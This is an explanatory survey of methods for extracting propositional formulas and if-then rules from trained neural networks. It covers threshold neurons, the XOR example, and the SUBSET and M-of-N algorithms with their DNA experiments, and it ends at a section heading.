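# Extracting propositional formulas from trained neural networks

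## What it means to read a neuron as a formula

An artificial neural network is a function made up of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron depends on a few numbers, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with access to a trained network can read these numbers, but they rarely show what the network has learned. Rule extraction is the attempt to replace them with a more readable logical formula or list of if-then rules that gives the same answers as the network, or nearly the same. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on rule extraction from feedforward networks, whose connections form no loops, and dates the first method to 1988.

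### Propositional formulas

A propositional variable stands for a statement that is either true or false, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Connectives combine variables into formulas. NOT x is 1 when x is 0. The formula x AND y is 1 when both variables are 1, and x OR y is 1 when at least one of them is. Exclusive or, XOR for short, is 1 when exactly one of them is. A truth table lists the value of a formula for every combination of its variables:

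| x | y | x AND y | x OR y | NOT (x AND y) | x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or NOT x. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of literals. For example, XOR in this form is (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). Each AND is the condition of one if-then rule ("if x and not y, then 1"), so any DNF can be written as a list of rules with the same conclusion, and vice versa.

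Every truth table has a DNF. Each row that ends in 1 contributes the AND of the literals that are true in that row, and the DNF is the OR of these ANDs. If no row ends in 1, the formula is the constant "false". Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise state that any mapping a network computes from true/false inputs to true/false outputs can be reproduced by a set of propositional rules. The row-by-row method can produce more rules than necessary. In their small example, one output copies an input p, and the method produces two rules for it, "if p and not q" and "if p and q", where "if p" would be enough.

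### The threshold neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b, the sum is

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

The activation function of a threshold neuron outputs 1 if z is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give both inputs weight 1 and change only the bias. With bias −1, z is −1 when both inputs are 0, 0 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1, so the neuron computes AND. With bias 0, the values of z become 0, 1 and 2, so the neuron computes OR.

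With a third input, a neuron can also compute functions between OR and AND. If all three weights are 1, a bias of 0 gives OR, a bias of −2 gives AND, and a bias of −1 gives "at least two of the three", which is an example of an M-of-N rule. This last function can still be written in DNF, as (x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z).

Trained weights are seldom whole numbers, but a neuron with 0/1 inputs can in principle still be read as a formula, because its inputs allow only finitely many sums. The formula depends on the bias as well as the weights. Suppose the inputs x, y and z have weights 2.3, 1.1 and −0.8. With a bias of −1.4, the sum is positive exactly when x is 1, so the formula is x, even though all three weights are far from zero. With a bias of −1.8, the input x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 gives −0.3, so the formula becomes x AND (y OR NOT z).

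The idea that such a unit amounts to a formula is much older than rule extraction. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes nerve cells in propositional logic and makes five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (incoming connections) are active at once. The only delay that matters occurs at the synapses. Any active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the net does not change with time, so the basic model contains no learning.

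McCulloch and Pitts's first theorem turns each neuron into a formula. The formula joins the members of each set of excitatory inputs whose synapses together exceed the threshold with AND, joins these sets with OR, and adds the condition that no inhibitory input is active. For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1, two synapses from x, one each from y and z, and an inhibitory input u. The sets {x} and {y, z} exceed the threshold, and any other set that does so contains one of them. The neuron therefore fires, one time step later, exactly when (x OR (y AND z)) AND NOT u is true. If y is itself the output of another neuron, McCulloch and Pitts replace it with that neuron's formula, and they repeat this step until only the net's outside inputs remain. The process ends because the net contains no loops. Later researchers applied the same method to trained networks.

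McCulloch and Pitts proved that their loop-free nets can compute only formulas that are false when all inputs are inactive. This excludes NOT (x AND y), which is true when both inputs are inactive. A modern neuron can compute this formula because it can have a positive bias, which lifts the sum above zero without any active input.

### From XOR network to XOR formula

Every threshold neuron with 0/1 inputs has a formula, but some formulas cannot be computed by any single threshold neuron. XOR is the standard example, and Jurafsky and Martin credit the proof to Minsky and Papert in 1969. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b did compute XOR. Output 0 on (0, 0) requires b ≤ 0. Output 1 on (1, 0) and on (0, 1) requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But output 0 on (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, a contradiction. A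 threshold neuron with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Functions whose 0 and 1 outputs can be separated by a line, or by a flat boundary in higher dimensions, are called linearly separable.

Two layers are enough. Two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output), h₁ and h₂, each receive x and y. Neuron h₁ has weights 1 and 1 and bias 0, and h₂ has weights −1 and −1 and bias 2. The output neuron receives h₁ and h₂ with weights 1 and 1 and has bias −1.

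| x | y | sum at h₁ | h₁ | sum at h₂ | h₂ | sum at output | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can extract a formula without this table by using each neuron's weights to find which partial settings of its inputs guarantee a positive sum. At h₁, setting either input to 1 guarantees a sum of at least 1, whatever the other input is. With both at 0 the sum is 0, so h₁ is x OR y. At h₂ the weights are negative, and setting either input to 0 guarantees a sum of at least 1. So h₂ is NOT x OR NOT y, which is the same as NOT (x AND y). At the output neuron, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 together guarantee a positive sum, but neither does alone, so its formula is h₁ AND h₂.

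Substitution now removes the hidden neurons:

output = (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y).

Multiplying out gives four ANDs: x AND NOT x, x AND NOT y, y AND NOT x, and y AND NOT y. The first and last are contradictions, so we can remove them. This leaves (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y), the DNF of XOR. The equivalent rules are "if x and not y, then 1", "if y and not x, then 1", and "otherwise 0".

*Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger) applies the same steps to a less tidy network, with two inputs A and B, four hidden neurons C, D, E and F, and weights that range from −3 to 5. Its neurons take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the sums but not the method. One output neuron has the formula (E AND F) OR (C AND D AND F). The hidden neuron F is active for every input, and substitution and simplification reduce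 the formula to A XOR B. The second output neuron is always active.

### Decompositional and pedagogical extraction

The procedure just described is decompositional extraction, which translates neurons one by one from their weights or activations and then combines the results. Pedagogical extraction learns rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. Both terms come from a taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995. The taxonomy also has a mixed class, "eclectic" methods, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe as examining the inner neurons but producing rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling networks for small devices, still uses this division to sort earlier extraction methods.

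Bader and colleagues apply both approaches to their small network. The naive pedagogical approach tries all four input combinations and writes one rule for each combination that activates an output. For the XOR output, both approaches give the same two rules. For the output that is always active, the pedagogical approach gives four rules, while the decompositional approach simply states that the output is always 1. Trying every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 of them.

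Practical pedagogical methods therefore sample inputs. The usual example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries the network on chosen inputs and grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that approximates the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik stress that TREPAN applies to networks in general and scales to large ones, which is plausible because it needs only the network's answers. However, we cannot use sampled answers to prove anything about untested inputs, and they leave the hidden neurons unexplained. By analysing the weights, we can establish results for all inputs at once, as with the neuron F. But decompositional extraction can also involve unnecessary work. In the XOR network, h₁ and h₂ are never both 0, yet a translation of the output neuron by itself has to cover that case too.

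### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted formula agrees with the network, while accuracy is the share on which it agrees with the correct answers. A formula with perfect fidelity should repeat any mistake the network has learned, because it is meant to describe the network.

Extracted rules are sound if, whenever the condition of a rule holds, the network gives the output that the rule predicts. A list of rules with the conclusion 1 is complete if every input on which the network outputs 1 satisfies at least one rule. A list that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) prove both properties for a restricted class of networks that they call regular, and guarantee soundness in the general case.

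The XOR network shows why one fidelity score cannot replace these two properties. Suppose one method extracts only the rule "if x and not y, then 1" and outputs 0 otherwise. The rule is sound but misses the input (0, 1), so the result agrees with the network on three of the four inputs, a fidelity of 75%. Suppose another method extracts x OR y. This formula covers both inputs on which the network outputs 1 but is wrong on (1, 1), so its fidelity is also 75%. The score also depends on the choice of inputs. On a data set in which x and y are almost never both 1, x OR y would score close to 100%.

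Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that authors who report "fidelity" or "completeness" often measure agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Wurm proves that checking a rule against the network itself is co-NP-complete for networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, t). A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no known algorithm can find one, or establish that there is none, in reasonable time for every network. The proof builds a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when a given logical formula has a satisfying assignment, so checking the rule "the output always stays below 1" is as hard as showing that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

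### Three senses of "cannot be translated"

Every truth table can be written in disjunctive normal form, so a threshold neuron with 0/1 inputs always has an exact Boolean formula. Researchers still report neurons that they cannot translate, but such reports mean little unless the researchers specify which class of formulas they considered.

Often the permitted form of formula is too narrow to express what a neuron computes. For example, a method that allows only one AND or one OR per neuron cannot translate the "at least two of three" neuron, while a method that allows DNF can translate it with three short rules.

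In other cases, a formula of the permitted form exists but is too long to use. A neuron with 30 inputs can require hundreds of millions of rules if each rule covers one row of the truth table.

The remaining sense concerns values between 0 and 1, for which the chosen logic may have no exact formula. Many activation functions produce such values. Jurafsky and Martin work through a neuron whose output is 0.70, a value that no two-valued formula can take. El Mekkaoui and colleagues observe that decompositional methods assume hidden and output activations are discrete after training. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, writes that approximation is unavoidable in two-valued logic. This is true for neurons with values between 0 and 1, but not for 0/1 threshold neurons. Leandro instead uses Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1. ReLU networks can produce values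 outside that range, so Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, have to scale the values down before any formula can match them.

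## Rules from single neurons, 1988 to 1993

The earliest extraction methods dealt with threshold neurons, or neurons that behave almost like them, so an exact Boolean formula always existed. The difficulty was finding it without trying every input and keeping it short enough for a person to read.

### Concluding from incomplete inputs

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions in a narrow field, such as fault diagnosis. Conventional expert systems of the 1980s relied on if-then rules that their builders had to obtain from human experts. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) replaced these rules with a table of integer weights that a learning program produces from examples. Gallant's program, MACIE, outputs if-then rules to justify its conclusions, even though the table contains none.

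Gallant tried the approach on an invented lemonade factory with eight unreliable readings and nine possible diagnoses (eight faults and normal operation). The obvious hand-written rule would base a diagnosis of a hydrogen fault on the two hydrogen gauges. The trained network also outputs this diagnosis when both gauges look normal but the other readings fit the pattern of a hydrogen fault.

MACIE can reach a conclusion while some inputs are still unknown, and later extraction methods use the same kind of calculation. In a small example of Gallant's, three conclusions compete and the one with the highest sum wins:

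- G1: −1 + 2V1 + 2V2 + 5V3
- G2: −2 + 2V1 − V2 − 5V3
- G3: 1 + 3V1 + 3V2 − 4V3

An input counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 while it is unknown. If we know only that V2 is true, the sums for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the unknown inputs can change this lead by at most |3 − 2| + |−4 + 5| = 2, so MACIE rules out G2. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and V3 could change that lead by 9, so MACIE prompts the user for V3. If V3 is true, G1 has 6 and G3 has 0, and V1 can change the difference by only 1. G1 then has the largest sum whatever V1 is, which gives the rule "if V2 and V3, then G1".

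MACIE needs such a rule only for the case at hand. To translate a neuron, we have to find all of them.

### Subset search

A subset search looks for combinations of inputs that activate a neuron regardless of its other inputs. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe their own version, SUBSET, and cite two predecessors, a 1988 paper by Saito and Nakano on medical diagnosis and Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991).

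The neuron's threshold θ is the value that the weighted sum of its inputs must exceed, and it equals the negative of the bias as defined earlier. (Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias instead of adding it, so their "bias" is θ.) All inputs are 0 or 1. To test whether a set of literals is enough to activate the neuron, we give every other input its least favourable value, which is 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. If the sum exceeds θ, the set is the condition of a valid rule. Each set needs only one sum because this worst case covers every combination of the other inputs.

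One of Towell and Shavlik's examples has three inputs B, C and D with equal weights and an input E with the negative of that weight. Let the weights be 1, 1, 1 and −1, and let θ be 1.5. The search starts with single literals. B alone guarantees only 1 − 1 = 0, because E might be 1. Pairs such as {B, C} or {B, NOT E} guarantee 1, which is still too little. Four sets of three literals guarantee 2:

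- B AND C AND D
- B AND C AND NOT E
- B AND D AND NOT E
- C AND D AND NOT E

The set of all four literals also passes the test, but the shorter rules already cover it, so the algorithm deletes it. The OR of the four remaining rules is a DNF formula exactly equivalent to the neuron.

The signs of the weights let the search skip many sets. Setting an input with a positive weight to 0 never helps to activate the neuron, so that input can appear in a rule only without NOT, and an input with a negative weight can appear only with NOT. With four inputs, this leaves 16 sets of literals instead of 81. Towell and Shavlik credit Fu with this reduction.

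Fu's algorithm, KT, also finds "disconfirming" rules, which conclude that a neuron is inactive. In the example, NOT B AND NOT C keeps the sum at 1 or below, whatever D and E are, so the neuron stays off. Fu applied KT to networks that detect wind shear from infrared sensors. *Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) gives a formal proof that the interpretation algorithm is sound.

Even with one literal per input, the number of sets doubles with each added input, so a neuron with 40 inputs has about a trillion sets. Researchers therefore had to limit the search, and each limit has its own drawback.

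Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, according to Towell and Shavlik, still obtained more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. A fixed limit also misses any rule that needs more conditions. For one of Towell and Shavlik's data sets, the lowest limit that would miss no rules could have required the search to consider more than 100,000 combinations of conditions.

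SUBSET instead limits the number of rules and searches in two stages. It first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than θ, using branch and bound to abandon a partial set as soon as no addition could lift it over θ. For each set it finds, it then looks for the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that could cancel the surplus. In the example, B and C exceed θ by 0.5, which E can cancel, so their rule needs NOT E. B, C and D exceed θ by 1.5, which E cannot cancel, so their rule does not mention E.

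Both stages stop after a preset number of sets. If the first stage stops early, some rules are missing and the list is incomplete. If the second stage stops early, a rule may lack a condition it needs, which would make the list unsound.

### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from SUBSET often repeat one pattern. Together, the four rules above apply exactly when at least three of the literals B, C, D and NOT E are true. A single M-of-N rule can therefore replace such a list of ANDs exactly. Their second algorithm, MofN, searches for M-of-N rules directly, treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable.

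Suppose a neuron has inputs x, y and z with weights 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, two further inputs u and v with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and a threshold of 7. The method has six steps.

1. **Cluster the weights.** Each weight starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This produces the clusters {x, y, z} and {u, v}.
2. **Average them.** Every weight in a cluster takes the cluster's mean, here 4.0 and 0.4.
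3. **Drop clusters that cannot matter.** The large cluster can contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the small one at most 0.8. Since 4.8 is below 7 and 8 is above it, u and v can never change the result, and the algorithm removes them.
4. **Retrain the biases.** The weights stay fixed while further training adjusts the thresholds. In this example 7 still works.
5. **Write the rule.** The neuron is active if 4.0 × (number of true inputs among x, y and z) > 7.
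6. **Simplify.** Since 7 ÷ 4.0 = 1.75, the rule becomes "at least 2 of {x, y, z}".

This rule agrees with the original neuron on all 32 inputs. The two smallest of the large weights add up to 7.9, which is enough to activate the neuron, while the largest one together with u and v adds up to only 4.9, which is not.

The margin can be much narrower. An example in Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* has three inputs with an average weight of 6.1, four with an average weight of 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, just below the threshold, so the small weights don't affect the result and the rule is again 2-of-3.

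Step 3 also tests each cluster in turn on the training data. The algorithm sets the cluster's contribution to zero for every training example and removes the cluster if this never switches the neuron on or off. A removed cluster could still matter for inputs outside the training set, so the rules can differ from the network on new inputs.

Averaging can change the formula too. If the threshold in the worked example were 7.95 and u and v were left out, the neuron would compute x AND (y OR z), because x and y together give 8.0, x and z give 8.1, but y and z give only 7.9. After averaging, every pair gives 8.0, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of 3", which is wrong when y and z are true and x is false. Retraining the threshold cannot recover the neuron's short exact formula, because with equal weights only the number of true inputs matters.

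If more than one cluster survives, step 5 produces a weighted rule. Towell and Shavlik give the example

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z).

Two inputs from the first group (10.2), one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5) are enough. Step 6 therefore replaces the weighted rule with three M-of-N rules or combinations of them. If a replacement would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted rule, and its output is then a simplified neuron rather than an ordinary propositional formula.

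Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs per neuron, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. The M-of-N format can also represent neurons that other formats cannot. The "at least 2 of 3" neuron, for example, appears again in later work on Łukasiewicz logic as one that no chain of two-input connectives can reproduce.

### Networks that start from rules

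The method depends on weights that fall into clusters. Towell and Shavlik designed it for networks whose weights usually cluster because the networks begin as hand-written rules. Their system KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translates a set of rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network and then trains the network on examples. Mooney and Shavlik place KBANN within wider 1990s research on revising hand-built rule bases to fit data.

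In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) translate a rule whose conditions are joined by AND by giving each plain condition the weight ω and each negated condition the weight −ω. The threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain conditions. For an OR of plain conditions, all weights are ω and the threshold is ω/2. They found that ω = 4 works well in practice.

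KBANN turns the rule "A if B and C and D and not E" into a neuron with weights 4, 4, 4 and −4 and threshold 10. The weighted sum of the inputs is 12 if all conditions hold and at most 8 if any condition fails. The neuron uses the logistic activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a smooth version of a threshold, where t is the sum minus the threshold. Its output is about 0.88 for a sum of 12 and 0.12 for a sum of 8.

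When two rules share a conclusion and each has several conditions, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden neuron and joins the two with OR. In Towell and Shavlik's example, one rule has conditions 1, 2 and 3, and the other has conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. A single neuron cannot represent both rules. The weights for each rule's conditions would have to add up to more than θ, so all seven weights would add up to more than 2θ. The weights for {1, 2, 4, 5} or for {3, 6, 7} would then also add up to more than θ, although neither set satisfies a rule.

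KBANN then adds inputs for features the rules do not mention, along with extra connections whose weights are close to zero, so that training can make use of those features. It trains the network by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that McCulloch and Pitts had already described how to turn rules into neurons. Their own contribution was to train the resulting networks.

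Before training, every weight is close to 4, −4 or 0. Towell and Shavlik report that training leaves the weights in loose clusters. Steps 1 and 2 of the M-of-N method tighten these clusters.

The extraction also depends on two assumptions about the trained network. One is that every hidden neuron is almost fully on or off. If a hidden neuron could output 0.5, a connection with weight 4 would contribute 2, and the number of true conditions would no longer determine the sum. Towell and Shavlik consider this assumption fairly mild because they can make the activation function steeper, which they do when they retrain the biases.

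The other assumption is that neurons keep their meaning during training. A neuron that began as the conclusion "minus 35", a site on a DNA strand, should still stand for that site afterward, so that the extracted rule can use the same name. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings "usually are quite stable" in the networks they examined, though they cite earlier work by Sutton that casts doubt on whether this holds in general. If meanings shift, the formula may still be right but have misleading labels, whereas intermediate values in hidden neurons can make the formula itself wrong.

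### Experiments on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, each with an existing set of imperfect rules. The inputs are sequences of DNA nucleotides, written as the letters A, G, C and T.

In the first problem, the network has to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that precede genes. The data consist of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. With four input neurons per nucleotide, the network has 228 inputs. The hand-written rules require exact matches at sites where real promoters vary, so they reject all 106 examples and classify half of them correctly.

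The second problem concerns splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 randomly chosen examples from a set of 3,190. The hand-written rules classify 61% correctly.

The comparison included SUBSET and three methods that do not use networks. EITHER edits the hand-written rules directly. C4.5 builds decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules. LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the hand-written rules as additional inputs. Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy on unseen examples by repeating tenfold cross-validation ten times. Each repetition divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

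On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than those from all four other methods, and not significantly different in accuracy from the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse. EITHER could not be tested on splice junctions because it does not handle negation, and its promoter results come from Ourston's thesis rather than a new run. The evidence for an advantage over direct rule editing therefore comes only from the promoter data set, which has 106 examples.

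Fidelity was also higher for the M-of-N rules. The table gives the share of training examples on which the rules agreed with the network.

| Problem | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

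(The promoter figures for M-of-N cannot all be exact, since the overall rate has to lie between the other two.)

These figures measure agreement on the training data, a practice Wurm criticises. They also don't show that the M-of-N rules usually failed to repeat the network's mistakes, which makes the rules a poor guide to why the network fails.

SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method produced fewer rules than the original hand-written sets, with about the same number of conditions. Towell and Shavlik counted the M-of-N rules before step 6, which can split one rule into several, so their count makes the rule sets look slightly smaller than they are.

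The promoter rules from a network trained on all 106 examples give a better idea of how readable the results are. The method reduced the network's roughly 3,000 connections to nine rules. One states that a promoter needs both a "minus 10" and a "minus 35" site, and the other eight describe these sites. The hand-written rules about the twist of the DNA strand are gone, as they were after EITHER edited the rules. Five of the eight site rules are still weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

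Even a weighted rule can have a simple reading, however. One of them requires

10 < 3.0 × (matches among four nucleotides) + 1.8 × (matches among two others).

Four matches in the first group give 12.0. Three give 9.0, and one match in the second group raises this to 10.8. Two matches in the first group and both in the second give only 9.6. The rule is therefore equivalent to "all four, or three of the four and at least one of the two".

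For comparison, Towell and Shavlik ran SUBSET on the same network with stricter limits, so that the list of rules would be short enough to print. These rules were right only about 75% of the time. Under three of them, a minus 35 site requires conditions a and b, a and d, or b and d, which is "2 of 3" written out in full.

### Why the rules sometimes beat the network

In *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, Towell (1991) reports that the extracted rules were often more accurate on new examples than the original network. Towell and Shavlik explain that the network had overfitted, using many small weights to fit accidental features of the training examples, and that extraction removed those weights. To support this, they changed training to reduce overfitting, and the promoter networks improved until the rules were no longer more accurate.

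This helps prediction but is a problem for extraction, because it lowers fidelity. Zhou later argued in *Rule Extraction* that researchers should not judge rules by fidelity if they are using a network to find good rules, or by accuracy if they want to understand the network.

Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons why their rules did better than directly edited ones. The first is that training can change a network in smaller steps than a program can change a rule. The second is that M-of-N rules suit DNA, where a protein may bind if enough of several possible bonds form. If the second reason is right, the method should have less of an advantage on problems without this structure. Towell and Shavlik reject the idea that M-of-N rules can express more than ordinary rules, because any M-of-N rule can be written as a longer list of ordinary ones.

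Towell and Shavlik also tested how well the network and the two extraction methods recover correct rules from a faulty starting set. They used the MONKS problems, an artificial benchmark of 432 examples described by six features. The correct answer to the first problem is an OR of four simple conditions. In the second, the answer depends on whether exactly two of six conditions hold. A single threshold neuron cannot compute this, but two M-of-N conditions can express it: at least two hold, and not at least three. Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, built networks from the damaged versions, and increased the number of training examples until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 examples correctly.

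In all but one of the plotted cases, the M-of-N rules reached this point with fewer examples than the network did. Whenever the method solved the second problem, it recovered exactly the correct rules. Since the test covers every possible input, these successes are stronger evidence than agreement on training data. However, the plots leave out seven of the fifteen damaged versions of the second problem. Starting from wrong rules had trapped the networks built from those versions in poor solutions, so they could not learn their training examples.

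### Networks trained from random weights

None of these experiments extracted rules from a network that started with random weights. Towell and Shavlik trained such networks on the MONKS problems, but only to see how many examples the networks needed (39% of the data for the first problem and 47% for the second).

They state that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions. When training starts from random weights, nothing makes the weights cluster, so averaging them may change what a neuron computes. The hidden neurons also have no names, so even an exact translation of each one would give us formulas for conclusions that nobody had defined.

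The same difficulty can arise inside a KBANN network. If the original rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may make an existing neuron represent it, and the neuron's label becomes wrong. Extra hidden neurons could represent the missing concept, but they start without a meaning, like those in a random network. Towell and Shavlik hoped that new training methods would help. They were working on one that alternates ordinary training with rounding the weights into clusters, so that the rules stay readable throughout.

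## How many rules an exact translation needs, 1994 to 2007

A subset search spends much of its time testing sets of literals that turn out not to be rules. Even without those tests, it would still have to write down every rule it found, and some neurons have far too many to list.

### Neurons with no short rule list

A neuron with bias −(k − 1) and m inputs of weight 1 has a positive sum exactly when at least k inputs are 1, so it computes the M-of-N rule "at least k of m". We can write this rule in DNF with one AND for each set of k inputs. There are C(m, k) = m!/(k!(m − k)!) such sets, or 252 for 5 of 10 and 184,756 for 10 of 20.

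No DNF for this neuron can have fewer ANDs. If an AND contained fewer than k unnegated variables, we could set those variables to 1 and all others to 0, and the AND would be true while the neuron was off. So every AND in a correct DNF has at least k unnegated variables. For any input with exactly k ones, some AND must be true, and its unnegated variables must be exactly those k. Each set of k inputs therefore needs its own AND. Negated variables would only make these ANDs longer, so the shortest DNF is also unique.

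Listing the rules for output 0 instead hardly reduces their number. The "10 of 20" neuron outputs 0 when at least 11 inputs are 0, which takes C(20, 11) = 167,960 rules.

Equal weights are the worst case for the number of rules. In the shortest DNF of any threshold neuron with m inputs, each input is either always negated or never negated, and no rule contains all the conditions of another. By Sperner's theorem, a collection of subsets of m things in which none contains another has at most C(m, m/2) members when m is even, so the neuron needs at most that many rules. Very unequal weights can require few rules. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, and the neuron never needs more than m rules.

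### Shorter formulas for the same neurons

In a DNF, AND can join only literals. If we allow AND and OR to be nested freely, the same neurons have much shorter formulas. For "at least 5 of 10", split the inputs into two groups of five. The condition holds if all five in one group are 1, or at least four in one group and one in the other, or at least three in one and two in the other. We can then split each group of five into two and three in the same way. Applying this method to the larger neuron as well gives these lengths:

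| Neuron | ANDs in the shortest DNF | Literals in the shortest DNF | Literals after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 of 10 | 252 | 1,260 | 98 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 1,847,560 | 1,176 |

For very large m, binary addition does even better. The number of ones among three inputs can be written as a two-digit binary number. Its right digit is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and its left digit is 1 when at least two are. Each digit has a short formula. Applying these formulas column by column turns any three binary numbers into two with the same total.

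The m inputs start as m one-digit numbers, and each round leaves about two thirds as many numbers, so the number of rounds needed to reach two numbers grows like log m. The number of steps needed to add the last two and compare the total with k also grows at most like log m. Each extra level of nesting at most doubles the length of a formula built from two-input connectives, so the total length is at most 2 to the power of a constant times log m, which is a fixed power of m.

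So the "at least k of m" neurons have exact formulas of polynomial length, and their translations can grow exponentially only when written as lists of rules. However, a formula that spells out binary addition is hardly readable, and "at least 10 of 20" is much easier to understand than either the formula or the rule list.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, look for short nested formulas directly. Their neurons fire when the weighted sum reaches θ. The algorithm first makes all weights positive by replacing inputs with their negations where necessary, and sorts the weights from largest to smallest. It then examines the largest weight, w₁:

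- If w₁ alone reaches θ, the formula is x₁ OR the formula for the remaining inputs.
- If the remaining weights together cannot reach θ, the formula is x₁ AND the formula for the remaining inputs with threshold θ − w₁.
- Otherwise the neuron has no formula of this nested kind.

For example, a unit might have weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and threshold θ = 1. Without x₁, the other weights sum to only 0.8, so x₁ is necessary, and the remaining threshold is 0.5. The last four weights sum to only 0.4, so x₂ is necessary too, and any one of the last four inputs supplies the missing 0.1. The result is x₁ AND x₂ AND (x₃ OR x₄ OR x₅ OR x₆), whereas a DNF needs four ANDs of three literals each.

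This test is fast, but few neurons with many inputs pass it. At most n!·5ⁿ functions of n inputs have such a formula, while the number of threshold functions is at least 2^(n(n−1)/2), which grows much faster.

The algorithm uses a second test to find M-of-N rules. A neuron computes "at least k of n" if its k smallest weights together reach θ and its k − 1 largest do not. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and θ = 0.8 computes "at least 2 of 5", which replaces ten ANDs. If both tests fail, the algorithm splits the neuron into the cases x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0 and tries again on each.

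The result is always exact but can be longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and θ = 29. It computes "at least 3 of the first 6", and the last input never matters. The M-of-N test fails because it includes that input, so the algorithm returns a formula with 34 literals.

### What the 1995 survey asked of a method

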